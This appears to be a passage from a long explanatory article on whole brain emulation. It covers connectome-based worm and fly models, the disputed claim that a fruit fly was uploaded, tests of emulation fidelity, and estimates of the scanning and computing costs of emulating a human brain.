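Randi and colleagues then fitted the strength and sign of every known connection in the model, but agreement was still poor. Part of the reason was signalling outside synapses. Mutant worms that lacked one form of it matched the wiring diagram somewhat better, and in normal worms some of these signals took effect in less than a second. It is therefore not safe to assume that chemicals acting outside synapses have only slow background effects.

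The worm and fly results conflict less than they appear to. Randi and colleagues compared the sizes of responses across most of the worm's head, a harder test than checking whether one motor neuron fires. A connectome may be good enough to identify the main path through a circuit but a poor guide to how strongly each neuron responds.

### Digital worms

Worm modellers have had a wiring diagram since 1986, but in 2011 Varshney, Chen and colleagues wrote in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* that the published diagrams were still neither accurate nor complete, and assembled a better one. The open-source project *OpenWorm* combined software for modelling the worm's neurons with a mechanical model of its body that can move through simulated fluid or gel.

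The more recent BAAIWorm, which its developers called *MetaWorm* in an earlier preprint, uses much more detailed neurons than the fly model. It divides each neuron into compartments with their own voltages, so signals can vary from one branch to another. Lifeboat Foundation's *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (2025) reproduces part of the BAAIWorm paper, which explains that the team combined data on the shapes, ion channels and connections of 136 neurons. The resulting network still lacked realistic activity, so they had to optimise it further. When connected to a virtual body, the finished model zigzagged towards a target, as real worms do.

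BAAIWorm includes only 45% of the worm's 302 neurons. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Maximilian Schons, a physician who led the work on Zanichelli and colleagues' report, judges the behaviour of both digital worms limited and often inaccurate. He also thinks they are remarkable achievements for projects with so little money. The lack of a convincing digital worm after four decades is therefore weaker evidence against wiring-based models than Randi and colleagues' direct measurements.

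### Many settings can fit the same recordings

Modellers can often fit the numbers they cannot measure by adjusting them until the model reproduces recordings from a living brain, but very different settings may reproduce the same recordings. Suppose that two excitatory neurons, A and D, always fire together during a recording, and that together they add 27.5 mV to the input of neuron C from the worked example. Each might contribute 13.75 mV, or A might contribute 26 mV and D only 1.5 mV. C fires at the same moments either way, so modellers cannot tell from the recording which is correct.

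The difference appears when A fires without D. Two spikes from A, 10 ms apart, would make C fire if A contributed 26 mV but not if it contributed 13.75 mV. Recording for longer does not help if A and D keep firing together, so the experimenter has to stimulate A alone. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to combine large recordings with this kind of targeted stimulation. The recordings are also incomplete. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and the best recordings cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and 50% of the neurons in the worm.

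A model of fly vision has a similar problem. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, combined local maps of the fly's visual system into a repeating pattern of 45,669 neurons of 64 types. The wiring fixed which neurons connected and the relative strength of many connections. This left 734 unknown numbers, such as how quickly each cell type responds and how strong a single synapse is between each pair of types. The team used deep learning, the training method behind modern AI, to adjust these numbers until the network could detect motion in video clips, without fitting them to recordings of neural activity.

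The team did this 50 times and compared the results with 26 earlier studies of real flies. Researchers already knew whether 32 of the cell types respond more to light getting brighter or dimmer, and the median prediction of the ten best models was correct for all 32. The models also correctly identified the fly's main motion-detecting neurons, T4 and T5. When the team kept the wiring but used random settings, the models still predicted responses to brightness well but predicted responses to direction poorly.

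Yet the 50 models did not all work in the same way. In real flies, T4c neurons respond to upward motion. They did so in one group of models, but they preferred downward motion in a second group and had no preferred direction in a third. The first group had only a slightly lower average error on the training task, at 5.297, compared with 5.316 and 5.357 for the other two. Knowing the wiring and the task was not enough to determine how the circuit worked.

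A single extra measurement helped a lot. When Lappalainen and colleagues kept only the models in which T4c preferred upward motion, those models also correctly predicted the responses of two other cell types, Mi4 and Mi9. Sparse wiring also helps because it leaves fewer connection strengths to find. In tests on artificial networks whose true activity they knew, the median correlation between true and predicted activity was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80% did. Real brains are sparsely connected, so a modeller needs far fewer extra measurements than one might expect from the number of neurons.

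### Why fixed synapses cannot learn

In the model by Shiu and colleagues, the connection strengths *w<sub>ij</sub>* never change. Only the voltages and inputs change, and these fade within tens of milliseconds. Once the activity has died away, the model is in the same state whether its sugar-sensing neurons have been activated once or a thousand times. A loop of neurons that kept itself active could hold a short-term memory, but the memory would vanish when the loop fell silent. The fly vision model has the same limitation, because deep learning sets its parameters in advance and they stay fixed while it runs.

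To learn as an animal does, a model needs update rules. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a well-known one, strengthens a synapse when the sender fires just before the receiver and usually weakens it when the order is reversed. In the worked example, this rule would strengthen A's synapses onto C, so C would fire more easily next time. Real brains have many such rules, and neurons also grow new connections and remove old ones. A map of one dead brain shows the result of these changes at death, but not the rules that produced them. An emulated person with accurate wiring but no update rules might remember life before the scan but would form no lasting memories after it.

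### How much detail would be enough?

Sandberg and Bostrom adapted a scale of eleven levels of detail from the neuroscientist John Fiala. From level 4 onwards, each level includes everything in the level before it:

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Modules that process information, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
| 3 | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
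| 4 | Spikes and the changing states of synapses |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages within neurons |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8 | States of protein complexes |
| 9 | Positions of those complexes inside the cell |
| 10 | Random behaviour of single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions |

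The fly taste model is roughly at level 4 and BAAIWorm roughly at level 5. An informal poll at the 2007 Oxford workshop favoured levels 4 to 6 for emulating a brain. Two participants were more optimistic about simpler models, and two thought that some details from levels 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least at first. The poll is weak evidence about the right level because it covered a small group who were interested enough in emulation to attend.

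Whole brain emulation depends on whether the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Software that emulates an old computer can track its bits and ignore its electrons, because the electrons' exact movements do not affect the logic. Turbulent fluids have no such separation, so nobody can predict the large swirls without simulating the small ones. If brains were like turbulence at every practical level of detail, emulating them would be infeasible.

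The next table compares the fly taste model with Zanichelli and colleagues' requirements for a "minimal brain emulation". The coverage entry uses the standard from Schons, who asks for a whole brain in a virtual body.

| Property | Minimal brain emulation | Fly taste model |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Complete, with verified synapses | Real connectome, with synapses found by software |
| Coverage | Whole brain, with a body | 127,400 neurons, no body |
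| Cell types | Diverse, possibly including glia | Excitatory or inhibitory |
| Neurons | Several compartments each | Point neurons |
| Plasticity | Full, including growth and pruning | None |
| Neuromodulation | Several interacting systems | None |
| Timing | Microseconds or faster | Individual spikes |

The timing requirement may be stricter than necessary, since Schons requires only millisecond timing. The fly model includes about 91% of the neurons in FlyWire's final count, so it just passes the report's 90% threshold for a "whole brain", but it is clearly not a minimal emulation. Philip Shiu, who led the work on the fly model, also co-wrote the report.

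Neuroscientists disagree about how much of this detail is necessary. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used the fly's wiring alone to predict that six cell types help it see shapes, though his predictions still needed experimental tests. Ila Fiete of MIT says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that early connectome-based models show some promise. She thinks the challenge will be extending them to a whole brain, because nobody knows what most of its circuits do. This is a serious problem for Lappalainen and colleagues' method, because researchers must know a circuit's task before they can train a model to perform it.

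Davy Deng, a doctoral student in an MIT laboratory that develops brain-mapping methods, told the McGovern Institute that the failure to emulate the worm shows that its wiring diagram does not contain enough information. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. His colleague Jeffrey Brown said that scientists do not agree on what a "good enough" model would be.

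The fly may also be unusually favourable. Mineault points out that wiring varies little between flies and determines much of what their circuits do, while learning matters more in the mammalian cortex. If so, the success of the fly models is only modest evidence that similar models would work for people, since an emulation would have to reproduce a person's individual memories and skills. Zanichelli and colleagues propose experiments to settle the question. Researchers would collect wiring, molecular data and recordings from the same small animals, find out which details improve the models' predictions, and use what they learned to infer how mammalian neurons behave from their structure.

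### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Two large projects tried to model mammalian brains before anyone had mapped enough of their wiring. The Blue Brain Project began in 2005 to build a digital rodent brain. The European Union's Human Brain Project started in 2013 with related goals and roughly €1 billion over a decade. According to Schons, Blue Brain produced useful tools and data, but several of its original goals proved harder to reach than expected.

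Blue Brain published models of parts of a rat's brain, including one with 4.2 million neurons, about 2% of the around 210 million that a rat has by Schons's figures. Nobody had mapped more than a small sample of a rodent's brain, so the modellers had to make assumptions about most of the connections. A smaller model of mouse visual cortex from 2020, with about 52,000 neurons, also relied on assumptions about most connections. Its developers inferred them from several datasets, then adjusted them until the firing matched recordings from live mice. These models can help scientists test ideas about how cortex works, but they are not copies of any particular animal's brain.

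## Has any animal been uploaded?

As of October 2026, nobody has emulated the whole brain of any animal. The best-known claim to have done so came from Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (8 March 2026), its chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the company's simulated fly "a real uploaded animal". Eon had connected a simplified model of a fly's brain to a virtual body that came with its own software for walking, which was useful engineering but far short of an emulation.

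### What Eon built

In Eon's video, a virtual fly follows taste cues towards pieces of banana, stops to clean itself when virtual dust collects on it, then carries on and eats. Two days after Andregg's announcement, Eon Systems published a technical post, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which describes the system as a combination of existing models. The brain is the spiking model that Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, and colleagues built from the FlyWire connectome. The body is NeuroMechFly, a published model with 87 joints and a shape taken from an X-ray scan of a real fly. It runs in MuJoCo, a program that calculates forces and contacts between objects.

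The brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds, in four steps:

1. Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activate the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads through the connectome.
3. Software reads the activity of a few chosen neurons and turns it into simple commands for the body.
4. The body moves, which changes what the fly senses next.

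Eon Systems admits that 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours. The neurons that the software reads in the third step are ones that earlier experiments had linked to particular actions:

| Action | Neurons that control it |
|---|---|
| Walking forward | oDN1 |
| Turning | DNa01 and DNa02 |
| Cleaning the antennae | Antennal descending neurons, such as aDN1 |
| Feeding | MN9, which moves the proboscis |

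Most of these are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. A real fly has more than 1,000 of them, and they work in groups, so Eon's handful can carry only a small part of what a fly's brain normally sends to its body.

The connectome helps determine when Eon's fly walks, turns, grooms or eats, but contributes almost nothing to how it moves its legs. Separate controllers do that, which Eon took from NeuroMechFly with slight changes. NeuroMechFly's developers had trained them to imitate the walking of real flies. Eon compares the neurons it chose to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let an observer predict where the car will go without simulating the engine. In a real fly, circuits in the nerve cord do much of the work of moving the legs, but FlyWire maps only the brain.

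Eon's engineers also chose some of the links by hand, such as how strongly a descending neuron's firing affects the fly's turning speed. They added the model of fly vision by Lappalainen and colleagues, but Eon calls its activity "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does. Neurons that detect an approaching object activate escape neurons in the brain model, but the body cannot yet flee. The brain model cannot learn, and it largely lacks internal states such as hunger, so it responds to sugar in much the same way however much the fly has eaten.

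### Where the accuracy figures came from

Andregg wrote that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy". He did not say what this measured, but it is probably the share of Shiu and colleagues' predictions that agreed with experiments. Those predictions came from a brain model with no body, so their accuracy doesn't show that the virtual fly behaves like a real one 91% of the time.

Eon's co-founder, Alex Wissner-Gross, gave a different number, writing in an announcement reposted by Human Progress that the earlier model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. That figure matches the model's score in Shiu and colleagues' test of which cell types move the proboscis. Gizmodo then reported that the virtual neurons' firing matches that of a real fly's brain with 95% accuracy, which nobody has shown.

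### The objections and Eon's reply

Kenneth Hayworth, who works on fly connectomics and has long advocated preserving brains for future uploading, called the video misleading in a statement on X. He thinks neuroscientists most need a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves electrically and chemically, which will take years, possibly decades, to complete. He expects someone will eventually publish a similar-looking video in which all 100,000 or more neurons behave as they would in a living fly. He accused Eon of claiming credit for that achievement in advance to raise money.

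The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a body model with built-in walking can hide the brain model's errors, because the body's controllers turn even noisy or badly timed signals into tidy steps. The virtual world may also be so simple that the fly has only one sensible thing to do at each moment. It meets dust, then a scent or taste to follow, then food, and a short list of rules could handle all of these.

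The foundation slightly overstates its case in calling the movements "hard-coded", since the walking controllers learned from real flies. But it is right on its main point, that a viewer who sees lifelike legs next to a display of flickering neurons naturally assumes the neurons are moving the legs.

Several scientists told The Verge, in *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), that Eon had not published enough for others to check its claim. Shahab Bakhtiari of the University of Montreal wanted a technical report with the code and simulation environment. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, wanted Eon to compare the simulated fly's behaviour with real data on clearly defined measures. He added that "the fly does not fly". Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said that Eon was "not even close" to capturing the whole brain, because its model lacked details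 such as neurotransmitters and the strength of connections. The model does include rough versions of both, but these are poor substitutes for measurements.

The Verge also pointed out that the virtual fly is not a copy of any one animal. The brain's wiring, the visual model and the body come from different flies. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, thought nobody should speak of an "uploaded animal", because an emulation would leave out everything except the brain.

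When The Verge put the criticisms to Andregg, he stood by his claim but conceded that the fly was not a perfect replica. He does not think of uploading as all or nothing, and described the system as an early version with many limitations. But by that standard, Shiu and colleagues' model would also have been a partial upload in 2024, before Eon gave it a body, and so would many other models that use real wiring. Shiu was more cautious, telling The Transmitter in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that it was fair to say the fly was "not a full blown copy", and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

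Eon next wants to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Startbase's *Neuroscience & AI* reports that this would take around 560 times as many neurons as the fly model, and that Eon is collecting wiring data and recordings of living tissue. Eon plans to map the wiring with expansion microscopy, according to Untapped Ventures, one of its investors.

The schedule is very hard to believe. Even the optimistic estimate in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* is about five years for the map alone, and Hayworth expects a mouse connectome to take a decade or more. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) argues that researchers should settle which data matter before moving on to mammals, and Eon's fly does not answer that question.

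### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a team at the University of Washington showed that a virtual fly's walking can reveal little about the brain model controlling it. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a model of the worm *C. elegans*'s nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained the combination to walk like a fly. Worms have no legs, so their nervous system did not evolve to control them.

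The system has three parts. An encoder turns signals from the fly's body into input for the worm's 302 neurons, the neurons respond, and a decoder turns the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. If *s* stands for the signals from the body, *x* for the activity of the worm's neurons and *m* for the commands to the legs, then, in simplified form,

*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*x*(*t*), *E*(*s*(*t*))), and *m*(*t*) = *D*(*x*(*t*)).

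The rule *f* is fixed, and comes from the worm's connectome and assumed values for properties that nobody has measured. Training adjusts only the encoder *E* and the decoder *D*, which are ordinary artificial neural networks. The team used deep reinforcement learning, in which software tries many small changes and keeps those that raise a score. Here, the score was higher when the legs moved more like those of a real walking fly.

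A simplified example shows why this can work. Suppose that the activity of two worm neurons rises and falls at the same rate, a quarter of a cycle apart, like sin *ωt* and cos *ωt*. By adding them in the right proportions, a decoder can produce a rhythm with any timing *φ* it needs:

sin(*ωt* + *φ*) = cos *φ* × sin *ωt* + sin *φ* × cos *ωt*.

Walking flies often swing three legs forward, then the other three. The decoder can therefore use *φ* = 0° for one set of legs and 180° for the other, regardless of which animal the two neurons came from.

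Brunton and colleagues suggest that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well, because all the learning happens outside the worm's brain. Engineers already use this approach, called reservoir computing, in which a fixed network produces many varied signals and training adjusts only how they are combined. Other virtual flies move realistically without a connectome. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes one that walks and flies under the control of an artificial network, which learned by imitating recordings of real flies.

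Lifelike walking is therefore very weak evidence of a faithful brain model whenever trained software connects the brain to the legs. The result does not show that the connectome contributes nothing to Eon's fly. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths in their model, sugar almost never activated the feeding neuron MN9. A shuffled brain connected to the same body would therefore rarely feed, though it might walk well.

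It is also unclear how closely the sphinx resembles Eon's fly. The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join its components, while Eon Systems describes controllers trained by imitation and links chosen by hand. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia, whose work Eon used, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly this way might produce a walking fly. He said nobody could tell whether Eon's model was more accurate than a random one until the company published its methods.

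The journal *eLife* published the sphinx paper with three public reviews. All three reviewers thought the warning valuable but wanted more evidence. One pointed out that the team had not tested its claim about random networks, and asked the team to replace the worm's connectome with a random network or a shuffled version of the connectome. The same reviewer thought the warning should cover any model with many trained parameters, regardless of how it was trained.

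The other two reviewers noted that worms crawl by bending their bodies rhythmically, so the training may have adapted a real biological rhythm to a new use. If so, the worm's brain might do much worse at a task such as navigating by sight. One of them also asked how the team would have recognised a useless model if it had put a fly's brain in the middle and not known in advance that the model was wrong. The team could not have found this out from the model's walking, so it would have needed other tests.

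### Can a fly's connectome play Doom?

In September 2026, software developers began connecting the newly released male fly connectome to video games. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) lists Doom, Super Mario 64 and Beat Saber. Gizmodo quotes the engineer Alex Wormuth describing his Doom project, in which each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons and software converts the network's activity into game controls. When the player takes damage, the software also stimulates two dopamine cells as reinforcement. The network could learn from this only if the model also had a rule for how dopamine changes its synapses.

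A connectome plays a game in a meaningful sense only if what appears on the screen affects its neurons, their activity determines the next move, and the result of that move affects what they receive next. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most do not work this way. The developer of the Beat Saber fly said that it had trained too heavily on one song and could not play others. It makes little use of what it sees, so it has mostly learned a fixed routine.

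Other projects do respond to the game, but with help that makes the connectome almost irrelevant. Some add a flexible trained network that reads the connectome's activity, much like the sphinx's decoder. Others use backpropagation, the standard method for training AI, to adjust the connectome itself until it plays well, so its settings may no longer resemble a fly's. In both cases, a random network might have learned to play too. Mineault is glad the public is interested, but says getting the whole loop to work with an intact connectome is still a research problem.

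The male map removes one of Eon's obstacles. It includes the nerve cord, so a future model could send signals from the brain through the fly's own walking circuits instead of a ready-made controller.

### How would anyone know that an emulation had worked?

The Carboncopies Foundation argues that scientists should judge an emulation by how closely its internal activity matches a living brain's, rather than by whether it reaches food. Researchers have not agreed on a full set of tests. Eon Systems said in March that it was drafting a framework for describing how faithful an emulation is.

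Predicting neural activity is an obvious first test of a fly emulation. Flies have a ring of neurons that works as an internal compass, and the active part of the ring shifts as the fly turns. An emulation should show the same pattern when its virtual body turns, and its other neurons should match recordings that its developers did not use to build it. Since no two flies behave identically, a reasonable standard is that the emulation predicts a fly's activity about as well as another fly's recordings would. It should also match recordings from a resting fly, because a model designed around a few tasks is most likely to go wrong outside them.

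Researchers should also disturb the living brain and the emulation in the same way. If silencing a group of neurons makes living flies turn left or stop eating, it should do the same to the emulation. A model that produces the right behaviour through the wrong mechanism will often fail this test. Shiu and colleagues' model did well on it for parts of the feeding and grooming circuits, but an emulation would have to succeed across the whole brain. The sphinx could not be fully tested this way, because its worm neurons have no exact counterparts in a fly.

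A faithful emulation would also learn. Living flies learn to avoid a smell paired with an electric shock, and gradually forget if the shocks stop. The emulation should do both at about the same speed, without engineers retraining it. Eon's fly would do neither, because its synapses never change.

Testing the emulation in situations it wasn't trained on would show whether it had only learned a routine. Researchers could put it on unfamiliar ground, or cover it in dust just as it reached food, and compare its choices with those of many real flies. They could also make it hungry or full, since real flies respond differently to the same food in each state. For every test, they should ask whether a randomly connected network could do the same, as Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested to The Transmitter. If a random network with equal training scores just as well, the result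 is not evidence that the connectome matters.

A model could pass all of these tests and still simulate only a typical fly. To show that they had emulated a particular animal, researchers would need to find something in the model that only that animal had learned. They could train one fly to avoid a certain smell, map its brain, and see whether the emulation avoided that smell when first exposed to it.

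## When could a human brain be emulated, and at what cost?

A human brain emulation is probably a few decades away, and human-level AI will probably come first. Scanning one brain with today's electron microscopes would cost trillions of dollars. The computers to run the emulation would cost far less, perhaps $1 billion to $2 billion, but this assumes that somebody already has the right model and update rules.

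### Why the scan would destroy the brain

The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap between two neurons at a synapse is only 20 to 30 nanometres, so a scan has to show details of about 10 to 20 nanometres. No method that works on a living person comes close. The best MRI scans of a whole living brain have voxels a few tenths of a millimetre across, which is more than 10,000 times too coarse in each direction. Each voxel contains roughly a thousand neurons or more.

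Light microscopes can image single neurons in living animals, but brain tissue scatters light. Even two-photon microscopes, which image deeper than most, reach only 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres into a mouse's brain. X-rays pass through the whole head, but the dose needed to image single neurons would damage living tissue.

Researchers therefore need a dead brain. The fixatives that preserve its structure kill every cell, and nobody can undo the staining, slicing or swelling that follows. X-ray imaging might leave a block of fixed tissue in one piece, but the person would already be dead.

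A destructive scan gives researchers only one attempt. If they realise afterwards that they should have stained a certain receptor, they can't go back. Zanichelli and colleagues think it will never be possible to record every neuron in a living human brain, so earlier recordings of the person's neurons couldn't fill the gap either. A careful team would therefore scan and emulate several mice before it risked a human brain.

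### From brain volume to microscope-years

The time needed to image a brain depends on its volume, the size of the voxels and the speed of the microscopes. For the fastest electron microscopes, which scan with 91 beams at once, the calculation goes as follows:

1. A typical human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres.
2. With voxels 10 nanometres on a side, each cubic millimetre contains 10<sup>15</sup> voxels, so the brain contains 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup>.
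3. A 91-beam microscope can record 3.6 billion voxels per second in short bursts, but only 100 to 200 million once downtime and changes of sample are included.
4. At 200 million per second, the brain would take 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> seconds, or about 190,000 microscope-years.

A microscope-year is one microscope running day and night for a year, so 190,000 microscope-years would take 19,000 microscopes ten years. At the lower speed of 100 million voxels per second, they would need twenty years.

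Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that an advanced electron microscope costs $1,000 to $5,000 per hour. A year has about 8,770 hours, so 190,000 microscope-years would cost between $1.7 trillion and $8.3 trillion.

Counting only the machines gives a much lower figure. Each costs $0.5 million to $10 million to set up, and about as much again to maintain over three to five years. If each lasted four years, the project would need about 48,000 of them, at a total cost of $48 billion to $950 billion. But even the most expensive machine would then cost only about $570 per hour. The hourly rates presumably include staff and other running costs, which a real project would have to pay, so the estimate in the trillions is better for today's methods.

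Expansion microscopy could eventually be much cheaper. LICONN, the expansion method for mapping wiring, took 6.5 hours to image 0.001 cubic millimetres of mouse brain with an ordinary light microscope. At that speed, imaging a human brain would take one microscope about 900,000 years, but the microscope was not built for speed. Some light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a whole plane of tissue at once, record voxels about 56 times as fast, but so far only at resolutions too coarse to trace neurons.

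| Method | Microscope-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy with 91 beams | 190,000 | $1.7–8.3 trillion |
| LICONN as demonstrated | About 900,000 | No good estimate |
| LICONN with light-sheet speeds | About 16,000 | $3–4 billion for the microscopes alone |

The last row assumes that someone can combine LICONN's resolution with light-sheet speeds, which nobody has yet done. It also assumes a one-year scan with 16,000 microscopes at $175,000 to $250,000 each, and leaves out the considerable expense of staff, chemicals and buildings. Expansion methods usually start with sections 50 to 70 micrometres thick. A human brain cut to that thickness, in pieces a millimetre wide, would make about 20 million pieces, and technicians or robots would have to put each one through four or five days of chemical treatment. If the modellers needed repeated rounds of staining to see different proteins,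 they would have to repeat much of the imaging too.

X-ray imaging is faster but still too slow. The SYNAPSE collaboration hopes its next phase will image 0.2 cubic millimetres per second, fast enough to cover a human brain in about ten weeks at 300-nanometre resolution. To see synapses at that resolution, researchers would first have to expand the brain about sixteenfold in each direction. This would increase its volume about 4,100 times, so the scan would take nearly 800 years at the same speed.

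### Tracing 86 billion neurons

Reviewers spent 3.5 hours proofreading each neuron in the human cortex sample. At that rate, proofreading a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours, or 150 million person-years. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a recent AI system, PATHFINDER, that reportedly makes proofreading 84 times as fast. If it worked equally well on human tissue, the job would still take 1.8 million person-years and cost about $36 billion at $10 an hour. Better software could reduce this a great deal, and proofreading is probably the part of the work that AI can most easily take over.

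Managing the data would be difficult but feasible. A one-year scan with two bytes per voxel would produce about 600 terabits per second. The compression method that shrinks electron microscope images 128-fold would reduce this to about 5 terabits per second. The detectors at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, can send on about 400 terabits per second after filtering. The compressed images would take up about 19 exabytes, more than most data centres can hold but well within what the largest technology companies could build.

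### From synapses to GPUs

Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Nvidia's H100, a common GPU, can perform about 67 trillion ordinary arithmetic operations per second and has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. Nvidia advertises far higher speeds for the dense matrix multiplication used in AI, but a brain emulation could make little use of them because the brain's connections are sparse and irregular.

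Suppose that each neuron has five compartments with realistic ion channels, and that synapses weaken and recover over a few seconds as real ones do, but do not learn. The model updates everything 10,000 times per second:

- Neurons: 86 billion neurons, at about 3.5 million operations per second each, need 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second.
- Synapses: 170 trillion synapses, at 8 operations per update, need 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup>.
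- Memory: at 16 bytes per synapse, the synapses take up 2.7 petabytes.

The total of about 14 exaflops (an exaflop is 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second) would fully occupy 209,000 H100s. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a summary by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) of their full report, gives a reasonably close estimate of about 10 exaflops for a human-scale model, along with 1 to 3 petabytes.

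In practice this design would need far more GPUs. Reading every synapse 10,000 times per second means moving 27 exabytes per second, and an H100 can read only about 3 terabytes per second from its memory, so moving the data alone would take about nine million GPUs.

Most of that computation is unnecessary, because human neurons typically fire only 0.5 to 4 times per second. A more efficient program would update each synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one step how the synapse has changed since the previous spike. This takes about 100 operations per spike.

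| | Update at every step | Update only after a spike |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 3.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| H100s needed for arithmetic | 209,000 | 4,800 |
| H100s needed to move data | 9 million | 12,000–36,000 |
| H100s needed to store synapses | 34,000 | 34,000 |

The right-hand column assumes that neurons average one spike per second and that scattered reads and writes achieve only 10% to 30% of the GPU's top memory speed. If neurons fired four times as often, moving the data could require up to 145,000 GPUs.

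With the better program, the number of GPUs needed depends more on memory than on arithmetic. Update rules for learning would add relatively few calculations but might double the information stored for each synapse, which would raise the number of GPUs needed for storage from 34,000 to 68,000. AI companies already run larger clusters. At about $30,000 per GPU, the hardware would cost $1 billion to $2 billion, not including networking, buildings and electricity.

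Engineers might save memory by storing numbers less precisely or by deleting the weakest synapses. Deleting half or more of the synapses could bring the total below 20,000 GPUs. But nobody has shown that a detailed brain model would still behave correctly, and some of the person's memories might depend on the deleted synapses.

The synapse count is also uncertain. Zanichelli and colleagues report estimates from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain. The most precise figure, 164 trillion, covers only the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles much of perception and thought, so the assumed 170 trillion is probably too low. With 1,000 trillion synapses, storage alone would take 200,000 GPUs, even without learning.

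Researchers have already run models with about as many neurons as a human brain. The Digital Twin Brain simulated 86 billion point neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. An earlier Japanese model of the cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons, ran 578 times slower than real time on a supercomputer with nearly 83,000 processors. Neither used a human connectome. The Digital Twin Brain's developers inferred its connections from brain scans with three-millimetre voxels. The models show that a network this large can run, but not that it would behave like a person.

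Simulating a body and its surroundings would add very little to the computing required. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a detailed body would need about 100 trillion operations per second and a convincing environment several hundred trillion. Roughly ten H100s could run both.

### How the 2008 estimates have held up

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 paper, often called the Roadmap, estimated the computing needed at each level of detail and the year when it would become affordable. Their cautious dates were based on processing power per dollar growing tenfold every 6.4 years, as it had for ordinary computers, and their optimistic dates on the faster trend in supercomputers. The dates for $1 billion follow the correction they suggested for a "Manhattan project".

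| Level of detail | Storage | Operations per second | Year for $1 million | Year for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: spikes and synapses | 8 petabytes | 10<sup>18</sup> | 2019–2042 | 2008–2023 |
| 5: ion channels and voltages | 10 petabytes | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2033–2068 | 2022–2049 |
| 6: small molecules | 1 exabyte | 10<sup>25</sup> | 2044–2087 | 2033–2068 |
| 7: proteins and genes | 10 exabytes | 10<sup>26</sup> | 2048–2093 | 2037–2074 |
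| 8: protein complexes | 100 exabytes | 10<sup>27</sup> | 2052–2100 | 2041–2081 |
| 9: positions of complexes | 1 zettabyte | 10<sup>30</sup> | 2063–2119 | 2052–2100 |
| 10: single molecules | 310,000 zettabytes | 10<sup>43</sup> | 2111–2201 | 2100–2182 |

The cautious dates have held up well so far. A billion dollars buys about 33,000 H100s, which together perform about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, enough for level 4. The H100 became widely available in 2023, the year of the cautious projection. The optimistic dates, 2008 for $1 billion and 2019 for $1 million, were much too early. A million dollars still buys less than 1/400 of the necessary speed.

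For spiking models on GPUs, memory is now a more serious obstacle than processing, the reverse of what Sandberg and Bostrom expected. The 8 petabytes their Roadmap gives for level 4 would fill the memory of 100,000 H100s, three times as many as a billion dollars buys.

The Roadmap's level 5 needs about 700 times as many operations as the five-compartment model above. The Roadmap assumed about 10<sup>15</sup> compartments, roughly one per synapse, while five per neuron makes only 4.3 × 10<sup>11</sup>. If five are enough, the cautious date for a billion-dollar machine moves from 2049 to about 2031, even without the saving from updating synapses only after a spike. If an emulation has to include proteins, nobody could build a large enough computer in the next few years. The date therefore depends far more on how much detail is necessary, which biologists are uncertain about, than on the exact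 price of GPUs.

These are dates for when the hardware would become affordable, and Sandberg and Bostrom did not present them as estimates of how likely an emulation was by then. Their conclusion that human emulation should be possible before mid-century also depended on level 5 being detailed enough.

### Could a preserved brain wait?

Someone who dies before emulation is possible might hope that a preserved brain could be scanned later. Preservation would also let scientists perfect the method on animals before they tried it on a human brain, which they could scan only once.

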